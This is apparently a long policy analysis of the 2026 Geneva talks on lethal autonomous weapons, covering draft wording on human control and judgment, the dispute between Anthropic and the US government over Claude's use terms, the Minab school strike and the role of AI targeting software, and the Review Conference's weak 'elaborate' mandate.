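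Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures in paragraph 38 were mandatory. The ICRC and Egypt said states must not treat them as optional. Australia, Canada and Israel saw them as examples, and Israel wanted to introduce them with "can include, where appropriate". Norway praised in den Bosch's introductory wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. The wording was diplomatically clever, but a future court or commander could not tell from it whether the measures were required.

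The individual measures came under pressure too:

- In den Bosch's proposal dropped the number of attacks, which Norway accepted was already part of the "scale of operation" but wanted to mention for clarity. Nigeria called the deletion a weakening of the package, and Denmark welcomed it.
- On self-modification, Belgium noticed that any human could authorise a change, even an employee of the manufacturer far from the battlefield, and wanted to specify a human operating the system. Israel proposed to forbid only changes that would violate IHL. Under Israel's version, the munition could enlarge its own search area without asking anyone, as long as its attacks stayed lawful.
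- On deactivation, the United States wanted to replace "in a timely manner" with a duty to neutralise the weapon, "to the extent feasible", once it no longer serves its military purpose. The phrase comes from the CCW's own rules on mines. The American delegate also suggested a new measure on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an attack where feasible, in response to Ireland's worry about long gaps between judgement and strike.

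In den Bosch circulated a revised report on 3 September. He had deleted the paragraph on manufacturing and stockpiling unlawful weapons, so the main paragraph on the human role became number 35, according to the United Nations transcript. He said many delegations could accept it but some still had concerns. That afternoon, India's delegate thought the paragraphs on the human role were "in a good shape", while the measures needed more work. Pakistan's delegate named paragraph 35 as one of the few places that still needed work, according to the United Nations transcript. In den Bosch moved discussion of the whole package to an informal meeting that evening.

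The paragraph numbers had changed again by the evening of 4 September. The measures seem to have been in paragraph 36 by then, because Türkiye's delegate cited 36(d) when he discussed changes to mission parameters in his statement denying that the text set new standards.

The report that the group adopted that night kept the requirement but reversed the order of its terms, calling for "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. It also specifies how people exercise them and includes related measures, according to the United Nations transcript of in den Bosch's presentation the following week.

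As Human Rights Watch pointed out, the final text dropped the reference to ethical considerations, which had been part of the measure on the chain of command since December, and the requirements of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The cuts came very late. In den Bosch's draft of 3 September still contained most of these terms, although Chile's delegate complained that explainability no longer had the same standing as the others. Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

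Losing the technical terms probably matters more for human control than losing the reference to ethics. A commander can limit the area and time of a search, but can't foresee much of what will happen within those limits if the munition behaves unpredictably. The ICRC had called adequate predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. A weaker safeguard remains, since the report, according to in den Bosch, requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects.

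Human Rights Watch also wrote that the final text had narrowed the applicable law from all international law to IHL alone. The summary by In den Bosch uses a slightly broader phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is close to one the United States had proposed. Norway's delegate thought it would still cover human rights law wherever that law applies in war. Governments that disagree about whether human rights law applies in war can all accept the phrase.

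### The dispute between Anthropic and the US government

Shortly before the March session, the AI company Anthropic and the US government argued over much the same question. Anthropic prohibits customers from using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. The Department of War, as the administration calls the defence department, pressed the company to change those terms, according to Varella. The Lieber Institute reported that the department wanted access for "any lawful use" and resisted extra restrictions in the contract.

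Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that the models were reliable enough and said that the mechanisms for the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers "don't exist today". The government then designated the company a "supply chain risk". A few hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

The meaning of "any lawful use", which Anthropic was asked to permit, depends on the argument in Geneva. The ICRC believes existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects. If so, the phrase already excludes weapons that nobody can control in that sense. If the law instead leaves the form of control to each government, the phrase excludes much less, and Anthropic's terms would have been stricter than the law.

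American policy on autonomous weapons comes mainly from Directive 3000.09, which the defence department issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The directive requires such weapons to be designed so that the armed forces can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use them. The department must also test the weapons realistically and review their legality. The appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the mission. The Lieber Institute's article suggests that a defence against drones might need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition over a city. It also says that, in practice, commanders and operators must be able to understand the system, intervene in it and override it when necessary. If so, American practice is closer to human control than the American wording in Geneva suggests.

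The difference between "human control" and "human judgment" matters for OpenAI's contract. In the wording Varella cites, the contract bars the company's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The directive's central standard is human judgment, and the US delegation told the expert group that IHL does not require human control. A department lawyer could conclude from these two points that the clause seldom applies. OpenAI could answer that the directive's requirements amount to human control, which is how the Lieber Institute's article seems to read the agreement. The clause would be clearer if it named the weapons or the decisions it covers.

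Varella connects the dispute with the American delegation's refusal to accept "human control" about a week later. The delegation had already opposed such terms in March 2025, so the dispute with Anthropic can't be the original reason, though the timing is suggestive. More likely, both reflect a wish to keep decisions about autonomy inside the government. The dispute shows that the department would not let a supplier rule out a fully autonomous weapon built with Claude, but it doesn't prove that the department planned to build one.

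Varella wrote on 11 March that American forces were still using Claude in the war against Iran despite the designation, and would reportedly continue until they had phased it out. They had also used it in the operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to the Wall Street Journal report she cites. Replacing software takes time, but relying on it in a war is hard to reconcile with calling its maker a security risk. This gives some support to Varella's view that the designation was retaliation.

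Anthropic's terms might have provided a safeguard that the law did not, at least for one model. But OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement, which shows how little one company's terms protect when a government can turn to a competitor. Varella quotes five scholars, including Jessica Dorsey and Ingvild Bode, who argued that companies cannot be the last check on unreasonable government demands. The expert group's report is not a binding safeguard either. The United States let it pass by consensus in September, but it is not law, regulation or department policy, so its call for "control and human judgment" would not by itself trigger the limit in OpenAI's contract.

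## What the Minab school strike shows about autonomous weapons

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, two days before delegations met in Geneva. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in the first 24 hours they struck more than 1,000 targets and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On the first morning, a missile strike also wrecked the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, during lessons. The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Girls and boys studied there on separate floors, though most reports call it a girls' school.

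### The strike and its victims

Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* reconstructs the morning of the strike from satellite images, videos and interviews with people outside Iran who had contacts in Minab. The bombing of Iran began at 9.45 local time. School staff started contacting parents at about ten, but many pupils came from surrounding villages and had to wait for a car. A satellite image taken at 10.23 shows the school undamaged. The provincial governor said the strike came at 10.45. A Minab resident said that most of the teachers who had stayed to get the children out died.

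The number of deaths is still uncertain. On 3 March the Iranian judiciary's news agency listed 66 boys, 54 girls, 26 teachers and four parents, 150 people in all. The following week Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175. The Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, published in September, cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 people, most of them children. A July CNN report carried by KEYT also cites Iranian state media but gives 168 children and 14 adults, probably because someone mistook the total for a count of children.

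Amnesty cites the Iranian authorities' figure of 156 deaths, including more than 120 children, which it could not verify independently because it had no access to the country and Iran had shut down the internet. O'Connor was still using 156 in late November. In September, UN investigators reported more than 150 deaths, about 120 of them children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The lower figures seem more reliable because they roughly match the judiciary's breakdown and the pictures of 119 dead children that the Iranian authorities published on 7 March.

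The weapon was very probably a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. On 8 March the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, ProPublica reported. Amnesty found that this missile hit the compound, not the school, and could not confirm that the fragments shown on Iranian television came from the school. But the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, and its top general, Dan Caine, had already confirmed that the navy fired them into southern Iran on the day of the school strike. The UN investigators later concluded that Tomahawks had hit the school itself.

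### The changing American account

President Trump told reporters on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran", and two days later blamed "Iran or somebody else". He offered no evidence. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating and that American forces never target civilians.

By 12 March a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault, an American official told reporters, and a formal investigation had begun. Its findings reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war, in April. An official told CNN that the command then needed more time because the failures went back years. In May the commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

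In July, the Pentagon still had not released the findings of its investigation into the school strike, and lawmakers were demanding them (Stewart and Ali, 2026). That month, an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

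The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its conclusions in September. Its three experts, appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd. They concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or blast damage from the compound. According to the report, as quoted by the activist site YAC News in *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the first munition hit the lower floor and the next hit the upper floor, where children had moved in the meantime.

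Even a precise hit on the intended building can be "indiscriminate" in law if the attackers have not properly directed the attack at a military objective. The finding therefore doesn't require proof that anyone knew the building was a school.

The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and its conclusions do not bind any court. The experts relied on satellite imagery, munitions analysis, interviews and Iranian statements, according to YAC News. Such evidence can show where a missile was aimed much better than it can show why it was aimed there.

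### A school recorded as a naval facility

The strike reportedly happened because American records were years out of date. The building had once belonged to the compound and, according to a representative of Iranian teachers' unions, had served as its headquarters. By 2016, new walls separated it from the compound, and it had its own gates to the street. Satellite images from 2017 and 2018 show painted walls and grounds like those of other schools in the area.

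In 2019 an American analyst flagged the changes at the site, but the note never reached the people who needed it, partly because the military's systems did not exchange information, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. Central Command took its coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building as a military target. Officers are supposed to check old entries against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but they apparently did not check this one well enough. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), an article on Völkerrechtsblog, links this failure to the rush of the war's first days.

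That check is also a legal duty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The same duty exists in customary law, so it binds the United States even though the country has not joined the protocol. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the time, information and equipment available. Commanders may rely on intelligence services for a distant target, but they must still consider how reliable the information is.

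Amnesty argues that verification was clearly feasible, since journalists used public images to establish within days that the building was a school. This comparison is slightly unfair to the planners, because the journalists already knew which building to examine and the planners had a thousand or more to check. But the planners also had far better intelligence and almost ten years to notice the wall, so the war's first day hardly excuses their failure to detect the school.

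Failing to verify a target breaches the law but is not automatically a war crime. Marta Bo, a researcher interviewed for the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), explained that a gross failure can be evidence that the attackers intended an unlawful attack or knowingly accepted the risk of one. She thought the failures at Minab were so plain that the attackers would find it hard to deny such intent or knowledge. Whether she is right depends on what individual officers knew, which the Pentagon's unpublished findings may show.

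Iran also had a legal duty to keep civilians away from military objectives as far as was feasible, and Amnesty says it therefore should not have placed a school next to a military compound. Even if Iran failed in this duty, the United States still had its own duty to check the target.

### What AI did in the campaign and what it did in Minab

In public arguments about Minab, people often conflate the claims that AI helped plan the war, that AI selected the school, and that an autonomous weapon destroyed it. The evidence for these claims differs greatly.

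American forces used AI to propose targets in Iran. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Maven, a decision-support system made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images and other intelligence. At the time, it included Claude, the model at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The number of targets the two armies struck is so close to this that some accounts may have confused targets suggested with targets struck.

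Cooper confirmed in March that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" but did not name them. He said humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

Whether AI helped put the school on a target list is much less clear. The Washington Post reported that the building was on an American list, but it could have been added without AI. Bo, citing the New York Times, thought Claude was unlikely to be the main cause of the error. Sources told Semafor that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Central Command declined to comment on any role for AI while the investigation continued.

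Other evidence suggests that AI may have contributed to the error. O'Connor mentions media reports that blame an over-reliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The agency whose imagery should have exposed the error also uses Maven, so the software could have affected the checking even if it did not propose the target. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike so that it could flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones. These changes suggest that Maven could have helped to catch the error, but not that it caused it, since an army might well improve its software after a mistake in which the software played no part.

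There is no good evidence that an autonomous weapon hit the school. A Tomahawk can steer itself over hundreds of kilometres, but in an attack like this one people choose the destination before launch. The UN investigators concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which also fits a missile sent to particular coordinates better than one that searched for its own target. The September text excludes attacks in which personnel have determined the specific target, so it would not cover this strike, even if Maven had proposed the school, as long as a person then chose it.

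### How the strike entered the debate

The fact-finding mission raised the strike publicly in Geneva during the week of the talks. Le Poidevin (2026) reported that on Wednesday 4 March, as delegations were finishing their first reading of the draft, the mission condemned the American and Israeli attacks, and Iran's retaliation, as contrary to the UN Charter. The expert group's meetings were a poor place to discuss an individual attack because In den Bosch had asked delegations to avoid political statements unrelated to the draft, and Russia had objected in advance to campaigners accusing states.

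The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council on 16 March that airstrikes had destroyed a school in Minab, according to UNOG Newsroom's *HRC 61* (2026). The Council discussed the strike again in an urgent debate on 27 March. It was well suited to hearing demands for an investigation and compensation, but it does not negotiate rules on weapons. It also had little influence over the United States, because the Trump administration had withdrawn from it.

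Campaigners used the strike mainly as a warning about AI in targeting. Amnesty asked investigators to examine whether AI had played a part in the intelligence, target selection and precautions, but did not claim that AI had chosen the school. It said that AI magnifies the risk of failures like this one, and that the law requires "meaningful human control" whenever armies use AI to plan or carry out attacks. Treaty supporters had developed that phrase for weapons that select their own targets, and Amnesty applied it to software that advises people. The United States and Israel deny that existing law requires human control even over autonomous weapons.

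A Ukrainian drone developer said the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth how much the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran.

Iran also used the issue. In November its UN ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, told the Security Council that rapid technological change increases the risk of miscalculation and civilian casualties, and condemned the use of AI as an instrument of aggression. Iran has not joined the CCW. Amnesty also accused the Iranian authorities of exploiting the bereaved families and injured children for propaganda. This is a reason to treat Iranian statements about the American strike with care, though it does not make the strike lawful.

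### The case that this was an ordinary error

The evidence made public so far fits an old kind of mistake. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had the wrong address for a Yugoslav military agency and the databases meant to catch the error still showed the embassy at its former site. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and another that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021.

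On this view, almost all the mistakes behind the Minab strike were made before anyone launched a missile, and many were made before the military had today's AI. Nobody read an analyst's note, two systems did not share data, and a label stayed the same after the building had changed. People could have made all these mistakes with paper files. The remedy would be better records and stricter checks, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not provide.

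AI might even have saved the school. Software can compare every old entry in a database with a recent satellite image, which is tedious work for people, and flag sites that now have a playground. Central Command seems to agree, since it responded to the strike by expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence. But Maven still can't correct errors in the military's official databases, so somebody has to act on what it flags, just as somebody had to act on the analyst's note.

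Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, partly answered this argument. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He said armies don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

If one target in a thousand carries a wrong label that nobody catches, a campaign against 100 targets would probably hit no mislabeled targets, while one against 13,000, the number O'Connor gives for the first month in Iran, would hit about 13. Software could therefore increase the harm by adding targets, even if it made no mistakes. It could also reduce the harm if it found wrong labels faster than it added targets. Nobody outside the military can tell which effect was larger in Iran, because the Pentagon has not published an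 error rate.

### The case that human approval gives weak protection

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target and that he expected mistakes. If officers approve targets at that pace, Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions offers civilians little protection. An officer may also stop checking targets closely after seeing the software get the last fifty right.

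The average exaggerates the problem, though, because many officers work at the same time and can prepare strikes on fixed sites long before a war. Fifty teams sharing a thousand targets would have 72 minutes for each, even if they did no work before the first day. Nobody has published how long anyone spent on the school.

More time might not have helped without better information or a reason to doubt the label. An officer who studied the file for an hour would still have read that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard, unless the file also contained a recent image or the analyst's note. Speed probably contributed by discouraging people from looking beyond the file, but the label had been wrong for years and went uncorrected in 2019, when nobody was under time pressure.

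Speed was also partly a choice, because a building can be attacked later, whereas a mobile missile launcher may disappear within minutes. Commanders did have a military reason to hit the naval compound at once, since a surprise attack catches people and equipment that would later disperse. That might justify a hurried attack on the compound's confirmed military buildings, but it is a much weaker justification for a hurried attack on a walled-off building 74 metres from the nearest confirmed military building that was hit.

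The strike falls outside the draft, but this argument still matters for it. The draft relies on human judgement to keep autonomous weapons lawful, and in Minab people apparently misjudged a single, fixed building. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon faces a harder judgement, and the same outdated database could lead that commander to send it into a street that used to be part of a military base. A requirement for human judgement would protect civilians better if it specified what the person must know, such as how old the intelligence is and when somebody last checked it. The September text comes close by requiring that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, but it does not mention the quality of the information.

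Opponents of strict rules can argue that human selection of the target did not save the children. A weapon that could examine a building just before impact might recognise painted playground markings and abort, much as Finland's delegate suggested autonomous weapons could. This is plausible, but it supports adding an abort function, not letting the weapon choose its own targets. The software would also have to recognise a school from above within seconds, possibly without seeing any pupils, since they were presumably indoors for most of the morning.

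### The case that the draft is too narrow

If software had proposed the school as a target and sent its coordinates straight to a launcher, the combined system might count as a LAWS, and the draft's measures on testing, training and human control would then apply. The draft would not apply if an officer had first looked at the proposal for ten seconds and pressed a button, even though the missile, the database and the children would be the same. This boundary gives armies a reason to add a person who checks very little. Supporters of wider rules can make this argument without proving that AI chose the school, because the danger exists wherever software proposes targets faster than people can examine them.

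Several measures in the draft would suit targeting software, including testing it in realistic conditions, reviewing important updates, looking for errors in its data and training officers not to trust it too readily. Bo pointed out that such platforms let planners choose their data sources and can flag old entries. In her view, failing to configure one properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. The legal researcher Natali Gbele argues similarly in the Völkerrechtsblog article that commanders who rely on AI must check the system's reliability as well as the target. If they are right, the duty to verify already covers targeting software, and new rules would mainly specify how to comply.

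That weakens the case for widening this draft. A wider text would also be hard to limit, because armies use software to store maps, translate intercepted calls and schedule flights, and any of these can affect which building a missile hits. The expert group needed two and a half years to describe weapons that select their own targets, and several governments accepted the result only with reservations. Adding decision-support software would have reopened negotiations over that description and probably ended the group's consensus.

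A separate set of rules for targeting software seems more promising. Chatham House thought a binding framework was unlikely in the short term, but argued that armies had their own reasons to develop rules, which could keep them from relying too heavily on AI and so reduce mistaken strikes that kill civilians. It pointed to a three-day informal meeting planned for June 2026 under the General Assembly's resolution on military AI, where governments and others could discuss the subject. The United States and Israel, which carried out the February strikes, had voted against that resolution.

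The Minab strike also shows a weakness in the December draft, which would leave each state to investigate its own strikes with no duty to publish the findings. The United States opened a formal investigation within two weeks, but nine months after the strike the families still had no published findings. A person chose the target, so a machine's autonomy did not make it hard to say who was responsible. Keeping people in charge of an attack may make it possible to hold someone accountable, but a government can still withhold what its investigation finds.

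## Whether talks by consensus can produce a treaty

CCW parties have agreed on treaties by consensus before. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, tightened the rules on mines in 1996 and adopted a protocol on unexploded ordnance in 2003, and the United States, Russia and China accepted all three texts. They have not adopted a protocol since. Those agreements also required less of the major powers, because none of them banned a weapon that a leading army considered essential.

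People who defend the convention say that rules on autonomous weapons will achieve little without the states that build them. A ban on drones that hunt infantry, for example, would protect few soldiers if the armies with such drones stayed out of it. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, India's delegate valued the CCW for bringing the major military powers together with a wider membership, according to the United Nations transcript. South Korea's delegate wanted all the major states involved so that the work stayed practical and effective. South Africa's delegate wanted negotiations but warned against moving them elsewhere, because separate forums could deepen divisions.

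Critics reply that the major powers consent only to texts that require almost nothing of them. Every party has the same veto, but a government that is happy with existing law loses little if the talks fail. A government that wants new rules loses years of work, so it is under more pressure to give way.

### Two warnings in March

Belgium's delegate told the closing meeting on 6 March that he did not want the draft caught up in a "deleting through consensus spree", according to the United Nations transcript. He said that delegations that wanted a broad, strong text had already made significant concessions, and he hoped the others would be similarly flexible in September. Pakistan's delegate had seen similar cuts in 2023, on the night when delegates asked each other "Can you live with it?" and removed almost everything.

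That question makes it easy to delete text, because one refusal is enough to remove a sentence, and delegations that want to keep it can insist only by putting the whole report at risk. At two in the morning, cutting a paragraph is also much quicker than rewriting it. In den Bosch answered that he would personally see it as a failure if the group could report only a good discussion.

### From the June text to the September report

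Supporters of a treaty went into the last session on 31 August with mixed results. The draft report of 7 July, which followed the rolling text of 5 June, was stronger than the December text on predictability and traceability but weaker on limiting targets.

The largest single cut came on Thursday 3 September, when In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language. The milder "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He left the subject to possible future negotiations. He also rewrote the next paragraph in words from the convention's preamble, which every party had already accepted.

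The first eleven delegations to comment on the revised draft mostly welcomed it. South Korea's delegate said the group had reached its destination, and Brazil and Canada called the text a landing zone. Switzerland's delegate called it the minimum needed to move forward and warned that any further deletion or dilution of its substance could jeopardize the whole package. Further cuts followed within two days, but Switzerland still joined the consensus. It probably judged that a weaker report was better than none, as states under pressure to give way usually do.

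In den Bosch dates the report's adoption to Friday 4 September, but The Express Tribune reported that states reached agreement on Saturday. Delegates probably stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice in which a meeting continues past midnight but officially remains on its last day.

The table shows the main losses between the earlier drafts and the adopted report.

| Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
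|---|---|
| States shall not manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that nobody can use lawfully | No such paragraph |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Only a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects |
| Regard for ethics in the chain of command | No reference to ethics |
| Compliance with international law as a whole | Compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict |
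| "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| A ban on use when people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | No recognition, according to Brazil, that existing law already bans weapons of this kind |

France's delegate said other subjects were missing or needed more work, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, and the technical side of testing.

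It is harder to say who pressed for each cut, because delegates did much of the bargaining in informal meetings. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changing widely supported provisions, while Austria blamed "a few delegations" without naming them. Other governments supported changes too, including Israel and the United Kingdom, which defended the new word order.

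The group also put the elements in the report's conclusions, as Russia had wanted in March, instead of in the separate annex that Brazil, Pakistan and Austria preferred. Not every change weakened the text, however, so Pakistan's fear of a repeat of 2023 came true only in part. The December draft said only that states "should" review new weapons, but the September paragraph on reviews seems to have used "must", at least for states that already had that duty. The report also kept the distinction between weapons that states should prohibit and weapons they should regulate.

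### What the group recommended, and how governments judged it

In den Bosch had not planned in March to include any recommendations, but the report ended with two. The first was that the Review Conference consider and endorse the elements, without prejudging the nature of an instrument or the result of later discussions. The second was that it decide by consensus on "the possible modalities of the future work of the Group".

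Neither recommendation mentioned negotiations. The second also assumed that the same group would continue, and that states would again decide by consensus how it should do so. Governments that wanted a treaty had accepted this wording to get a report, so they went into November without a recommendation to negotiate, which was what they wanted most.

In den Bosch called the result "monumental" when he presented it the following week. He said it was nobody's preferred outcome and each delegation had made difficult concessions, but these were not a loss because the work would continue. Russia's delegate welcomed the report and hoped the conference would endorse it. He wanted the group to have a new mandate as a forum for discussions, and said Russia's position on regulation had not changed.

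Austria's delegate said the level of ambition was "quite below our expectations", though he called the common understanding no minor feat. He argued that another mandate to deliberate would not settle the remaining issues. Human Rights Watch thought the report did not reflect all the progress the group had made but gave states enough to start negotiating.

These judgements rest on different standards, so they conflict less than they seem to. In den Bosch judged the report against the group's mandate, which was to produce agreed elements, and the group did so after years of agreeing on very little. Austria judged the report against the treaty it wanted. Russia could welcome the report because it required no change in Russian policy.

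### Proposals for the Review Conference

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Under the proposal, an expert group would meet for 25 days in three sessions during 2027 and submit a draft to that year's annual meeting, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his accounts are detailed but not neutral.

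Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) cites a Guardian report that on 22 October a group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. The United Kingdom did not join them. The next day Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, circulated a slower plan for 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) adds that Belgium had warned that month that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

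The conference eventually found a president in Julien Thöni, a Swiss ambassador. The day before it opened, diplomats expected Russia to object to the usual practice of letting observer organisations such as the European Union speak, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on Monday 16 November, which threw the five-day meeting into disarray.

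### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

A clear majority supported Schialer's plan early in the week, and a dozen states backed the faster timetable. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes what happened to the plan over the week's last two days.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or alternatively "consider and formulate"; a "protocol", or alternatively an "instrument or instruments" |
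| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | First a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that was presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2.00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
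| By 3.30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework treaty with protocols attached. Mixing binding and non-binding parts was less strange, and Switzerland had said in September that it was open to this, although it wanted a binding instrument. The later versions were a problem because they no longer specified which parts would be binding.

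The talks ended in a compromise just before five in the morning on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. States agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, until 2028. They did not say whether the instrument should be legally binding or should prohibit anything.

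Russia's role is the clearest. Both Stanciuc and Løvold report that it blocked formal negotiations, and its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. By 2 a.m. the majority had already given up the promise of a binding treaty, and Løvold mentions only Russia as still objecting.

The United States seems to have mattered more at the earlier stages. Swissinfo, quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), named it among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, which nearly 100 countries supported. Løvold blames both governments equally in his headline, but his account suggests that the last concessions were for Russia alone. Thöni said only that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer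 robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report.

The outcome was fairly close to the American delegate's position in September, when he asked for a mandate of several years and spoke of work to develop an instrument. It was much further from the 25 days of treaty negotiations that the seven states had proposed.

### What the new mandate allows

The parties had already used the verb "elaborate" in the mandate they adopted in December 2021, when they told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In the 2023 mandate, they asked it to "formulate" a set of elements (United Nations, 2025). The work has therefore progressed from possible measures to elements and now to a whole instrument, though this took five years.

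"Elaborate" can also mean writing a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that convention in 2024. But the cybercrime mandate used the word "convention", while the November mandate uses "instrument", which could equally be a political declaration or a set of guidelines. Russia probably objected to "negotiate" because of what others could demand of it later, and it can now say that it never agreed to negotiate a treaty.

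Even if supporters of a treaty had won in November, a single government could still have blocked the protocol. Under either October proposal, the CCW parties would have had to adopt the finished text, and they usually do so by consensus. A negotiating mandate does not guarantee agreement. The parties had one for cluster munitions, and their attempt at a protocol failed in 2011. A mandate still helps because it sets a goal and a date, so other governments can see who prevented agreement. Without an agreed goal, a government can prolong the discussion for two years without appearing to break a promise.

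Officials mostly presented the result as a success. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward, and Thöni expected the work to sort out which weapons the law forbids and which ones states can regulate. The reported wording does not require the instrument to do that, because Russia had the reference to prohibitions and restrictions removed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but said people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing because it did not match the urgency of the problem.

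The parties could try to avoid the veto without leaving the CCW. In September Panama's delegate suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority can call a conference on a new protocol. By then 70 of the 128 parties, a majority, had backed negotiations, but they don't seem to have tried to call a conference in November. The conference would still have had to decide how to adopt its text. Elvira Rosert argues that it could vote, but this has never been tested on a new protocol. A vote might also drive out the major powers, whose participation is the main reason for staying in the CCW.

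Panama also proposed limiting meetings to five days if the parties merely repeated the old mandate. This would spare small delegations from spending weeks on talks that another government has no intention of finishing, though every government would keep its veto.

### The General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. On 29 October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold reported. Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

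The majority is very large but has not grown since the first such resolution won 164 votes in 2023. The United States, which did not oppose the 2024 resolution, has joined the opponents, although the 2026 text also asked for more. The five opponents together cast only 3 per cent of the votes, but in Geneva three weeks later, where decisions required consensus, Russia could block one alone.

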